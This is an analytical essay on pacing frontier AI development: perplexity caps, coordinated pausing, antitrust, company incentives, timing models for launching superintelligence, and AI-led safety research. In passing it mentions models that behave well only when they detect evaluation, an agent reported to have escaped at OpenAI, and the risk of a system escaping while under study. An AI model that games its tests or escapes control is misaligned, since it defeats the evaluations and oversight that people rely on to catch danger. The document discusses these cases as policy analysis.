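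Developers could also game a limit on pre-training perplexity. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to any token containing a Z. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones.

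Even honestly reported perplexity figures can mislead, because companies split text into tokens differently. David Manheim, who took part in the 2023 debate on pausing, points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026) that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of one quarter. If one treats the word as a single token, its perplexity on that word is 4. If the other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, although it predicts the word no better. A simple limit on perplexity would therefore stop Anthropic sooner. OpenAI employees replied that this was easy to adjust for, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could test every company on a shared set of texts.

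Better algorithms are harder to deal with because researchers could keep discovering them under a cap and save them for later. This overhang could let capabilities jump if someone stole the methods or the agreement collapsed. In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues for limiting AI research itself, preferably by capping the computing power it uses. Larsen and colleagues also prefer other ways of pacing, but would welcome a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance. They think the extra time is probably worth the overhang, and that companies could improve a flawed standard once they had one.

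### Pausing when a model fails a test

An older scheme leaves developers alone until a test finds something dangerous. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
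4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds.

This scheme combines coordination with short, targeted halts. It has few drawbacks while models pass their tests. Because rivals stop as well, a developer that reports a danger loses time but does not fall behind them. The scheme's main weakness is that it depends entirely on the tests. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when they are being evaluated, and a model that behaves well only during tests would not trigger a pause.

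The paper describes four versions of a pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or agree with one another to pause under certain conditions. They could also hire one auditor to test all their models, and pause whenever any model failed. In the strictest version, the law would require both the tests and the pause.

The biggest legal obstacle is antitrust law. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by rival companies to delay better products looks much like such an agreement. Good intentions may not be a sufficient defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled against engineers who had banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would endanger the public. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself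 was harmful, and AI companies would have to make a similar argument about a race.

The risk probably differs between the four versions. A company that pauses on its own judgement has made no agreement. A direct pact among rivals is the most exposed, and a shared auditor may not help much if the companies have all agreed to obey it. A legal duty to pause mostly avoids the problem, because companies would be following the law rather than a private deal. This is one advantage of the legislation Amodei now proposes.

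Companies have also asked for an exemption from antitrust law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse", though they want safety talks to go ahead under a different structure. Their suspicion is reasonable if the exemption is broad, since executives allowed to discuss the pace of development could easily move on to prices or customers. A narrow exemption that required government officials to be present would be harder to abuse.

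### The benefits and the costs

The advantage that advocates of coordination mention most is that people keep the benefits of AI. Altman and Brockman point to scientific discovery, treatments for disease and defence against cyberattacks. This is an advantage only over a halt, because coordination would delay those benefits compared with an uncoordinated race, and that delay is a cost.

Advocates of coordination also expect to keep a lead. Amodei says coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Whether a lead survives depends on the kind of limit. Suppose one company is six months ahead of another. If both halve their speed, the gap in capability stays the same, and the second company needs twelve months to reach the leader's current level. If both accept a fixed ceiling at that level, the second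 company reaches it in six months and the lead disappears. A rival outside the agreement catches up in either case, so the United States keeps its lead only if China also slows down or export controls hold it back.

Amodei also counts a less formal benefit, which he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices persuaded them to join, and he says those companies become much more interested in a practice after a few such messages. This approach needs no agreement, so it raises few antitrust problems. He admits that it works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. The evidence is mostly his own experience and concerns practices that help companies hire, so it is less useful for judging whether a rival would copy a costly delay.

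The most obvious cost is slower development. OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped, and that it did so "at a real competitive cost". Agreements spread that cost across competitors, but customers and investors still have to wait.

Sharing information is another cost. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures shows competitors more clearly where it stands, but thinks the need for shared safety measures outweighs this. Embedded evaluators would see far more, including training methods that a rival or a foreign government would want.

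Regulatory burden is another cost. Assessments and audits take staff and time, and a small developer has less revenue to pay for them than Anthropic or OpenAI. Rules that apply only to the most capable models would spare most small companies, but not a new company trying to reach the frontier.

### Do the companies profit from their own advice?

Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, says slowing the frontier "functions like a moat", meaning it protects the companies already there. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues this more fully. He says Anthropic is winning the race, has had two profitable quarters and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine, but notes that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also thinks Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, for example by making its rivals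 adopt tests and audits that it already uses.

Karpf's most practical objection is to the evaluators. Supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who need a company's permission have no such power. If they earn much less than the company's engineers, they will eventually apply for jobs there, and if the industry pays them as much as the engineers, they depend on its money. Karpf compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at its client Enron. The legislation Amodei proposed in November would meet part of this objection by making evaluators compulsory. It would still have to settle who chooses them, who pays them and whether they can take a job with the company afterwards.

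OpenAI's political activity gives critics another reason for doubt. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a New Deal* (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI praised some of OpenAI's ideas on auditing and incident reporting. But Calvin also pointed out that OpenAI executives were behind lobbying by Leading the Future, a political group that promotes industry-friendly policies, and that Brockman was a major donor.

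A financial interest is a good reason to check a proposal carefully, but it doesn't show that the proposal is wrong. People outside the companies also want slower development. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project call it "extremely necessary and urgent", and they criticise OpenAI's yardstick without rejecting the aim. Some of the companies' proposals would also hurt the companies themselves, because a fixed ceiling restricts the leader first and publishing perplexity figures helps competitors.

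The objection is more convincing as an explanation of what the companies leave out. They have a strong incentive to prefer a slowdown that lets them keep selling better models to a halt that doesn't, even if the halt would be safer. Amodei's statement that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission is some evidence of good faith, but a company can make such sacrifices and still be a poor judge of whether it should exist. Karpf wants governments to write and enforce the rules. Amodei also wants legislation, so the remaining dispute is largely about how much influence the companies should have over its content.

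## How much risk would justify delay?

Scher and colleagues think a 10 percent chance of extinction is far too high, while Amodei worries about people who will die of diseases that AI could have cured. To compare these concerns in a common unit, philosophers and economists have built models that use years of life or the value of consumption. They use these models to calculate how much risk is worth taking and how long it is worth waiting. Their estimates of the highest acceptable risk range from under 1 percent to more than 90 percent. Most of the difference comes from whose lives they count and how much they think people gain by living far longer or becoming far richer.

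### Now or never

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Without superintelligence, people still age and fall ill, and about 170,000 die every day. Other writers' comparison to Russian roulette leaves out this danger, because a person who declines to play is safe.

He takes a *person-affecting* view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. An *impersonal* view also counts people who might live later. Extinction is much worse on an impersonal view, because it also prevents every generation that would have followed.

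Without superintelligence, he assumes, the average person has about 40 years left, since global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, medicine might hold everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

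(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. A 3 percent chance of 1,400 years averages out to 42 years, slightly more than the 40 that people already expect.

The break-even risk is much lower if the medical gains are small. It would be 33 percent if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life.

### Now or later

People could also wait while researchers make superintelligence safer. In Bostrom's second model, *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch. The chance that a launch kills everyone starts at *P*₀ and falls at a rate *r* as safety research advances, so after *t* years it is

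*P*(*t*) = *P*₀ × e^(−*rt*)

If *r* is 0.1, the risk falls by about a tenth each year. The next section deals with what determines *r*.

A person survives until the launch with probability e^(−*m*₀*t*). The survivors then have a probability of 1 − *P*(*t*) of living another 1/*m*₁ years on average. Adding the years that people live before the launch gives a life expectancy of

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *P*(*t*))/*m*₁

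The best launch date is where the derivative of *E*(*t*) is zero. After cancelling the common factors, this means

*m*₁ − *m*₀ × (1 − *P*(*t*)) + *r* × *P*(*t*) = 0

The middle term is the cost of waiting, the chance of dying just before a launch that would have succeeded. The last term is the benefit, the fall in the risk of the launch itself. The small first term is the value of the ordinary life people live in the meantime. Rearranging gives a simple rule, which is to launch when the risk has fallen to

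*P*(*t*) = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

If the risk is already lower than this, waiting reduces life expectancy. Solving for *t* gives the formula in the paper's appendix:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*P*₀ × (*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Suppose *m*₀ is 1/40, *m*₁ is 1/1,400 and the starting risk is 50 percent. If *r* is 0.1, the threshold is 0.0243/0.125, or 19 percent, and the risk takes about 9.5 years to fall to that level. The table shows the results for other values.

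| *r* | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 10% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69% | None | None | 26 years |
| 0.05 | 32% | None | 8.7 years | 20 years |
| 0.1 | 19% | None | 9.5 years | 15 years |
| 0.5 | 5% | 1.5 years | 4.8 years | 5.9 years |

For someone who starts at 50 percent risk, the wait is longest when safety progress is moderate, at about 9.6 years when *r* is about 0.08. Faster and slower progress both shorten it. If *r* is 0.5, the risk drops below 5 percent in under five years, and waiting longer gains little. If *r* is 0.01, waiting isn't worthwhile, because a year's delay lowers the risk by only half a percentage point while 2.5 percent of people die.

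If the risk starts at 10 percent, delay is justified only if the risk falls by about a fifth or more each year, and even then for at most 19 months. So a risk that Scher and colleagues consider intolerable justifies hardly any delay if the only aim is to lengthen the lives of people now alive.

In the model, a delay can last much longer than the ideal and still be better than none. With a starting risk of 50 percent and *r* at 0.1, launching at once gives a life expectancy of 700 years, and waiting the ideal 9.5 years gives about 900. Any delay of up to 27 years, nearly three times the ideal, is still better than launching at once.

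The model also exaggerates how many people would die during the wait. The model's yearly death rate of 1/40 means about 200 million deaths a year in a population of 8.2 billion. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, which is lower because most people are not yet old. Using the real death rate of about 0.75 percent in the rule lengthens the wait from 9.5 years to about 21. The best wait would be between those two figures, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

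### Discounting, better lives and caution

Many people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about the next year of their lives. If they discount the future at a rate *ρ*, the threshold becomes (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *ρ* + *r*). Discounting lengthens the wait because most of the 1,400 years are far away, while the danger of dying in a failed launch is close.

Better lives after the launch have the opposite effect. If each year would be twice as good, people have more to gain by getting there soon, and an impatient person feels this especially strongly. For a starting risk of 50 percent, Bostrom's formulas give these waits:

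| *r* | No discounting | 3% discounting | 3% discounting, life twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | None | 29 years | None |
| 0.1 | 9.5 years | 11.6 years | 6.7 years |
| 0.5 | 4.8 years | 4.9 years | 3.9 years |

When safety progress is slow, adding an ordinary discount rate of 3 percent changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. Assuming that life is also better after launch makes launching immediately best again. With discounting alone, though, the stakes are fairly small. Launching immediately is worth 16.3 discounted years of life, never launching is worth 18.2, and waiting 29 years is worth 18.6, so a person with these preferences would lose little by giving up superintelligence altogether.

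Better lives can shorten the wait only up to a point. With 3 percent discounting and *r* at 0.1, even an infinitely good future would not justify an immediate launch if the risk were above 35 percent, because a short wait would improve the odds of reaching that future.

People also dislike gambling with their lives, and few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Bostrom allows for this with estimates from health economics in which the value of a lifespan rises with its length to the power 0.74. That lowers the break-even risk for launching now rather than never from 97 percent to about 93 percent. But someone with those preferences and 40 years to live would accept a coin flip between immediate death and a little over 100 more years, which many people would surely refuse. The estimates also come from health economics, where nobody has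 to choose between 40 years and 1,400. A more cautious person would accept a much lower risk from launching.

### Pausing early or late

So far *r* has been constant. In a more detailed model, Bostrom supposes that safety research speeds up sharply once developers have a system capable of superintelligence but have not deployed it widely, because they can study that system and use it to help with the research. This burst lasts weeks or months. Progress stays fast for about another year, then slows as the easier problems run out.

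Under these assumptions, the best plan is usually to pause for months or a few years just before deployment. In many scenarios, the best plan also speeds up development beforehand to reach the productive period sooner. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This result favours a late pause over the early halt that Scher and colleagues want. But it depends heavily on the burst, which Bostrom assumes rather than measures, and on developers being able to pause at the most competitive moment of the race.

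He adds safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. Such tests are good at catching a system with a 90 percent risk but poor at telling a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. With tests, developers should base the launch decision on the results instead of fixing a date in advance. They should launch soon after a run of passes and keep working after failures.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, finds a stronger case for pausing early. Gan models an 18-month period that begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when it beats top human experts at nearly everything. Gan follows the AI Futures Project's judgement in putting the chance of catastrophe over that period at 75 percent if nobody slows down. A pause stops only the part of the danger that comes from training a stronger model, not the part that comes from having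 a capable model in the world.

An extra month of pause reduces the danger if

*m* × *A* > *w*

Here *m* is the fraction of all later hazard that a month of safety research removes, *A* is the total hazard still ahead, and *w* is the hazard from pausing for a month. A total hazard of *H* means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*). At the start, *m* is about 0.086, *A* is 1.39 and *w* is 0.002, so a month's pause removes about 0.12 of hazard. The benefit of pausing shrinks over time and turns negative at about month 16, because by then the existing model is dangerous and little development remains for safety research to make safer.

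In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start, with computing power moved from capability research to safety, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. Pausing later is clearly better only if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of what researchers learned earlier stops being useful. Even then, the best pause, which begins after nine months, leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, only slightly less than the 30 percent for pausing at the start. However, the scenario starts with AI that can already automate software engineering, so an early pause there could still come later than the halt in the 2025 draft treaty.

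Gan also considers a regulator who doesn't know how productive safety research will be. Suppose the regulator promises to keep the risk below about 5 percent a month and to delay no stage of development by more than a year. To meet the limit, the final model's danger would have to be halved about 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even with every chip doing safety research, so the work would take about 17 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the year's delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises. The figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgements and Gan's own assumptions rather than from data, but any plan that promises both safety and a short delay faces this conflict.

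### If future generations count

Taking an impersonal view, Bostrom (2003) argued for almost the opposite priority in *Astronomical Waste*. He imagined a civilisation that spreads to other stars and supports enormous numbers of people. On his most conservative estimate, every second of delay in settling the local supercluster of galaxies loses more than 10 trillion potential lives.

Extinction would lose the whole future, while a delay would lose only a tiny part of it, because galaxies last for billions of years and any delay that people could realistically cause would last for years or decades. If the usable future lasts a billion years, 1 percent of it is 10 million years, so lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of at least 10 million years.

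The two papers are consistent. Even in 2003, Bostrom thought that someone who cared only about existing people would have to balance safety against speed, because those people need to live long enough to benefit.

The timing rule has an impersonal version. Ordinary deaths no longer count against waiting, because new generations replace the old. The cost of waiting is now *b*, the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity first. If we assume that a successful launch would end that danger too, the chance of a good outcome is highest when people launch at

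*P*(*t*) = *b*/(*b* + *r*)

Suppose *b* is 0.1 percent, *r* is 0.1 and the risk from AI starts at 50 percent. The threshold is then 1 percent, and the best wait is 39 years instead of 9.5. If *r* is 0.01, the best wait is about 170 years, while someone who counted only existing people would launch at once.

These waits become much shorter if the world is dangerous without AI. *Pause For Thought* guesses that the chance of ruin or steep decline within a century is more than 50 percent. If we treat all such outcomes as permanent, *b* is about 0.7 percent. With *r* at 0.1, the wait falls from 39 years to 20. So concern for future generations supports a very long halt only if the other dangers are small or people can reduce them without superintelligence.

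### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones measures the benefits of AI mainly in consumption. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he asks how long society should run an AI that each year makes people 10 percent richer but has a 1 percent chance of ending humanity.

How much risk would justify delay depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Economists describe this with a curvature parameter, *γ*. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. If *γ* is 2 or more, extra money soon adds very little, and wellbeing cannot rise above a fixed limit however much people consume.

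In Jones's first model, society should keep running the AI until

*v* = *g*/*δ*

where *g* is the growth rate, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction and *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk, *g*/*δ* is 10. Society should therefore continue until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times what they consume in a year.

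If *γ* is 1, society should stop after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and humanity has run a one-in-three chance of extinction. If *γ* is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has grown 57 percent and the total risk has reached 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, *g*/*δ* falls to 5, and society should stop at once for either value of *γ*. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, so the useful result is how much the answer depends on them.

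His second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk of extinction. Society either adopts the AI and accepts that risk, or never adopts it. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting.

| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
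| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

For *γ* of 2 or 3, unlimited wealth barely raises the acceptable risk, but doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years raises it to more than a quarter. Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra money does. This is also why Bostrom's break-even figure is so high, since he counts the gain entirely in years of life. The case for taking large risks therefore depends much more on medicine than on economic growth.

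In Jones's model, with *γ* at 2 and infinite consumption, giving future generations more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI brings no medical gains. If AI halves the death rate, the extra weight raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because future people would live longer too. The apparent conflict with *Astronomical Waste* arises because Jones compares AI now with no AI ever. If people can wait and get the same medicine later, future generations lose very little from a delay.

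Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay while safety research lowers the risk. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model in *'The AI Dilemma'* by adding the option of a pause. After correcting an error in the code, Houlden found that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cautions that models of this kind use *γ*, which describes how one person spreads consumption over time, to determine how much extinction risk humanity should accept. Someone could not mind uneven income and still refuse to risk everyone's lives. The results for *γ* = 1 are therefore poor evidence that a one-in-three chance of extinction could be acceptable.

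### Objections to the arithmetic

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his model can stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. Critics reply that the same arithmetic would justify an atrocity. If a government could give 3 percent of people 1,400 years of life by killing the other 97 percent, average life expectancy would rise from 40 to 42 years, the same gain as in the gamble with a 97 percent chance of extinction. Almost nobody would accept this. The critics add that the gamble is worse in one respect, because the 3 percent who survived the killing could have children, whereas extinction leaves nobody.

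Bostrom answers that 97 percent is only the risk above which launching no longer raises life expectancy. He does not claim such a risk is acceptable, and he built the later models because the first one leaves out so much. He also thinks killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same, and that the massacre would distribute its benefits far more unequally.

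This is a good defence against the charge that he endorses mass killing, but in making it he also concedes that life expectancy leaves out much of what matters in the choice. The difference between killing people and letting technology advance is also less reassuring for the developers, who would be building the thing that might kill everyone. The problem remains in the later models, with smaller numbers. In the example with a 9.5-year wait, people still launch at a 19 percent risk of extinction.

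Jones points out the same weakness in his own work. The people in his model treat the death of 10 percent of the population and a 10 percent chance of human extinction as equally bad, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse, and accounting for that view would lower the acceptable risk.

A related objection is that existing people care about more than their own lifespans. They want their children to live, and many want humanity to continue after they are gone. Suppose people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. In the example with *r* at 0.1, they could wait about 20 years instead of 9.5, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 percent to 7 percent. Even a modest concern for the future makes a much longer wait acceptable, because near the best date, waiting longer reduces life expectancy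 only slightly.

Bostrom discusses concern for relatives but thinks it roughly cancels out, since people also have ageing parents who need cures soon. That reply doesn't address the wish for humanity to survive. He says the person-affecting view is only one part of a more complicated morality. He also argues that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than about all possible future people. This is true of most public spending, but a government can neglect the distant future and still regard extinction as much worse than the deaths of its present citizens.

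The assumed medical gains are also open to doubt. It matters whether superintelligence would almost end ageing. If it raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the best wait would be 20 years with *r* at 0.1, and 74 years with *r* at 0.01. The exact figure of 1,400 years matters little. If people could expect a million years instead, the wait of 9.5 years would shorten only to 9.2.

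Averages also don't show who benefits. If half of humanity never received the new treatments, the break-even risk would fall only from 97 to 94 percent, even though the excluded half would be risking their lives for no extra years. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because the old, sick and poor have the least to lose and the most to gain, but for the poor this is true only if the treatments reach them.

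Ordinary medical progress could reduce the harm from delay. Bostrom says that if people became confident of cutting age-related decline by 90 percent within five years without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching it. He doubts that near-term AI will cut death rates quickly, since new treatments need long trials and must then reach billions of people. But anyone who expects specialised AI to bring major medical advances during a halt has good reason to favour a longer one.

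### Where a halt and coordination come in

These models estimate the harm from delay, but they do not cover how to bring one about. Bostrom treats the launch date as something a single decision-maker can choose, and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Gan assumes that the laboratory obeys the rules and represents its rival only as a deadline. In Bostrom's timing model, a halt and a slowdown do the same harm if they delay superintelligence by the same number of years. The two policies can differ in *r*, the rate at which the risk falls, and in the chance that the restraint holds.

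Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent, and *r* is 0.1 under a slowdown, because researchers can study better models, but only 0.05 under a halt. If both hold for as long as people want, the best wait gives a life expectancy of about 900 years under the slowdown and 770 under the halt. Launching at once gives 700. Now suppose the slowdown has a probability *k* of holding, and that if it fails it does so immediately and the race resumes with the original risk. Its value is then

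700 + 200 × *k*

If *k* is above about 35 percent, the slowdown beats a halt that is certain to hold. With the roughly even odds that modellers gave the deal in *AI 2040*, it gives 800 years.

Advocates of a halt would dispute the rates. They might say that researchers do better safety work without competitors rushing them, so that *r* is 0.1 under a halt and 0.05 under a slowdown. The halt would then be better unless its chance of holding was less than about a third of the slowdown's. They could also object that Bostrom's timing model leaves out any danger from AI before the launch, which favors a slowdown because capabilities keep rising during one.

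## Does extra time make AI safer if development has stopped?

The case for either option depends on *r*, the rate at which safety research lowers the risk of launching superintelligence. Nobody has measured *r*, and because nobody has aligned a superintelligence, there is no record of how the risk fell as researchers learned more. But some evidence about what helps researchers learn bears on whether they would progress faster under a halt or under slow development.

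Some delay can be worthwhile even if *r* is small. Carlsmith notes that about 0.75 percent of people die each year, and puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 percent. He concludes that another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. A fall of one point a year requires an *r* of only 0.02 if the risk starts at 50 percent, or 0.1 if it starts at 10 percent. Carlsmith thinks researchers could easily manage this for a few years, while they solve the easier problems, but maybe not for decades. He assumes that they can keep working on real AI systems and that AI does much of the work.

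### Which models do researchers need?

Amodei says that slowing down in 2023 to work on alignment would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria", but he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks developers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if slowing down gave them even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and they used that time to advance alignment. He doesn't quantify the reduction or explain how he estimated it.

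This is a fairly good argument against having stopped in 2023, but a weak one against stopping now. If current models really do offer an almost endless amount to learn, researchers could spend a year or two studying them without anyone training their successors.

Bostrom has a better reason to keep going, which is the burst of safety progress he assumes will follow once researchers can study a system capable of superintelligence. Until then, they can only study its predecessors and develop methods that they hope will carry over. Afterwards, they can run the real system under restrictions and see how it fails as they slowly raise its capability. Bostrom calls the burst a "safety windfall". In his model, safety research goes through five stages:

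| Stage | Length | Safety progress |
|---|---|---|
| Before the system exists | As long as development takes | Moderate |
| Just after it exists | Weeks to months | Very fast |
| Next | About a year | Fast |
| Next | Several years | About as fast as before the system existed |
| After that | Indefinite | Very slow |

Suppose, with invented rates, that the risk is 50 percent and ordinary research cuts it by a tenth each year. With the new system, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70 percent for three months and 30 percent after that. A year's pause before the system exists lowers the risk to 45 percent, while a year's pause just afterwards lowers it to 28 percent. Ordinary research would take more than five years to lower it that far.

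Researchers could plausibly learn much more from testing the advanced system itself, because people usually learn more from testing a machine than from testing an earlier design. But that knowledge would be useless if the system escaped while they were studying it. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can safely test a system capable of superintelligence.

A late pause may also be impossible. Bostrom points out that it is unclear which developer is ahead, and that the leader's advantage is only a few months. *The Closing Window* examines how governments could lose all ability to restrain AI, for example because chips spread, algorithms keep improving or somebody releases a catastrophically dangerous model. But Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and be less willing to pause again when it would help.

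felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, recommends moving slowly through a "critical window" of capabilities, in which efforts to reduce risk have the most effect. If Amodei is right about current models, that window may already be open. Advocates of an early halt and advocates of a late pause would then have less to disagree about, since a halt that would have been early in 2023 would no longer be early now.

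### Research without new models

Researchers still can't reliably explain a model's choices or set its goals directly, and they could spend years working on both problems with existing models.

Theoretical research needs even less computing power. In an online discussion of *AI 2040* started by the AI Futures Project, one commenter argues that the most promising alignment work has almost no use for large amounts of it, and probably won't for a few more decades. The commenter would therefore prefer less computing power in the world, because that would slow the big laboratories without slowing the theorists. But a theory of alignment has to be tested eventually, and it may fail on a real system even if it works on paper.

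A halt also stops the problem from changing while people work on it. New models can behave in ways that earlier ones did not, so some of what researchers have learned goes out of date. Under slow development, safety research has to advance faster than capabilities, and having better models to study is an advantage only if it does.

How much safety research could continue under a halt depends on the rules. Many alignment methods work by training a model, and the 2025 draft treaty would restrict further training even of existing models. Researchers could find a flaw in a frontier model and still be unable to try a large-scale fix. Carlsmith makes the related objection that plans that only stop development can neglect the research that the extra time is for.

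The length of the halt matters too, since researchers might run out of things to learn from the same models. Suppose that everything today's models can teach would remove 60 percent of the risk, and that researchers learn a third of what remains each year. Suppose also that slow development has no such ceiling, but that research removes only about a tenth of the remaining risk each year because people must keep dealing with new models. These numbers are invented, but they show how the comparison can change over time:

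| Years of delay | Risk removed under a halt | Risk removed under slow development |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | 42% | 26% |
| 10 | 59% | 63% |
| 20 | 60% | 86% |

The halt is ahead for almost nine years and then falls behind. If research is no faster under a halt to begin with, the halt is never ahead. But if a halt lets researchers concentrate, stopping for a few years and then developing slowly could be better than halting or developing slowly the whole time.

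### Can AI do the safety research?

Carlsmith thinks human alignment researchers are too few and too slow to solve a hard version of the alignment problem quickly, so he considers it very important to get AI to do the work safely. Under a halt, the AIs doing this research would stop getting more capable, although people could still run many copies of them. How much they could help would therefore depend partly on how good they were when the halt began.

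Anthropic estimates in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervised the work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which might share Claude's blind spots. It is good evidence that Anthropic is quickly handing a lot of work to Claude, but it doesn't show how much of Anthropic's safety research Claude could lead, or how well.

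Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR, an outside group, examined internal Anthropic data over about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that much of the acceleration came from AI. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning properly. The finding is also about capabilities, and AI that speeds up research shortens the time available for safety work unless something holds capabilities back.

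*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared AI with human experts on eight open-ended problems typical of frontier AI research. Each of 20 models designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while the same coding agent did the programming. This separated a model's judgement about experiments from its skill at writing code. The budget was 40 hours on an H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever ran out first. Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

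The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it needed less than half the experimental computation to reach the same score. The 95 percent confidence interval for that figure is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were only eight problems. The model also cost about a thirtieth as much per run. Frontier models' efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, but their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration. *TasteVal* shows that AI can do very good experimental work once someone has chosen the problem. It doesn't test whether AI can choose the right problem, and its problems come from AI research in general rather than safety research.

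AI seems to be weaker at making that choice. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched human communities on broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches. This test has its own bias, because it would count a brilliant idea as a miss if no human had published it.

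A benchmark from Anthropic in August 2026 is closer to the question. It contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the task is to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced safety researchers preferred. Other human researchers would agree with those preferences an estimated 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent. With so few pairs, Claude's result is only about two standard errors better than guessing. Newer models may do better, since AI's judgement has been improving. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of choosing the next step at difficult points in real research. Claude's score against human researchers on that test rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026.

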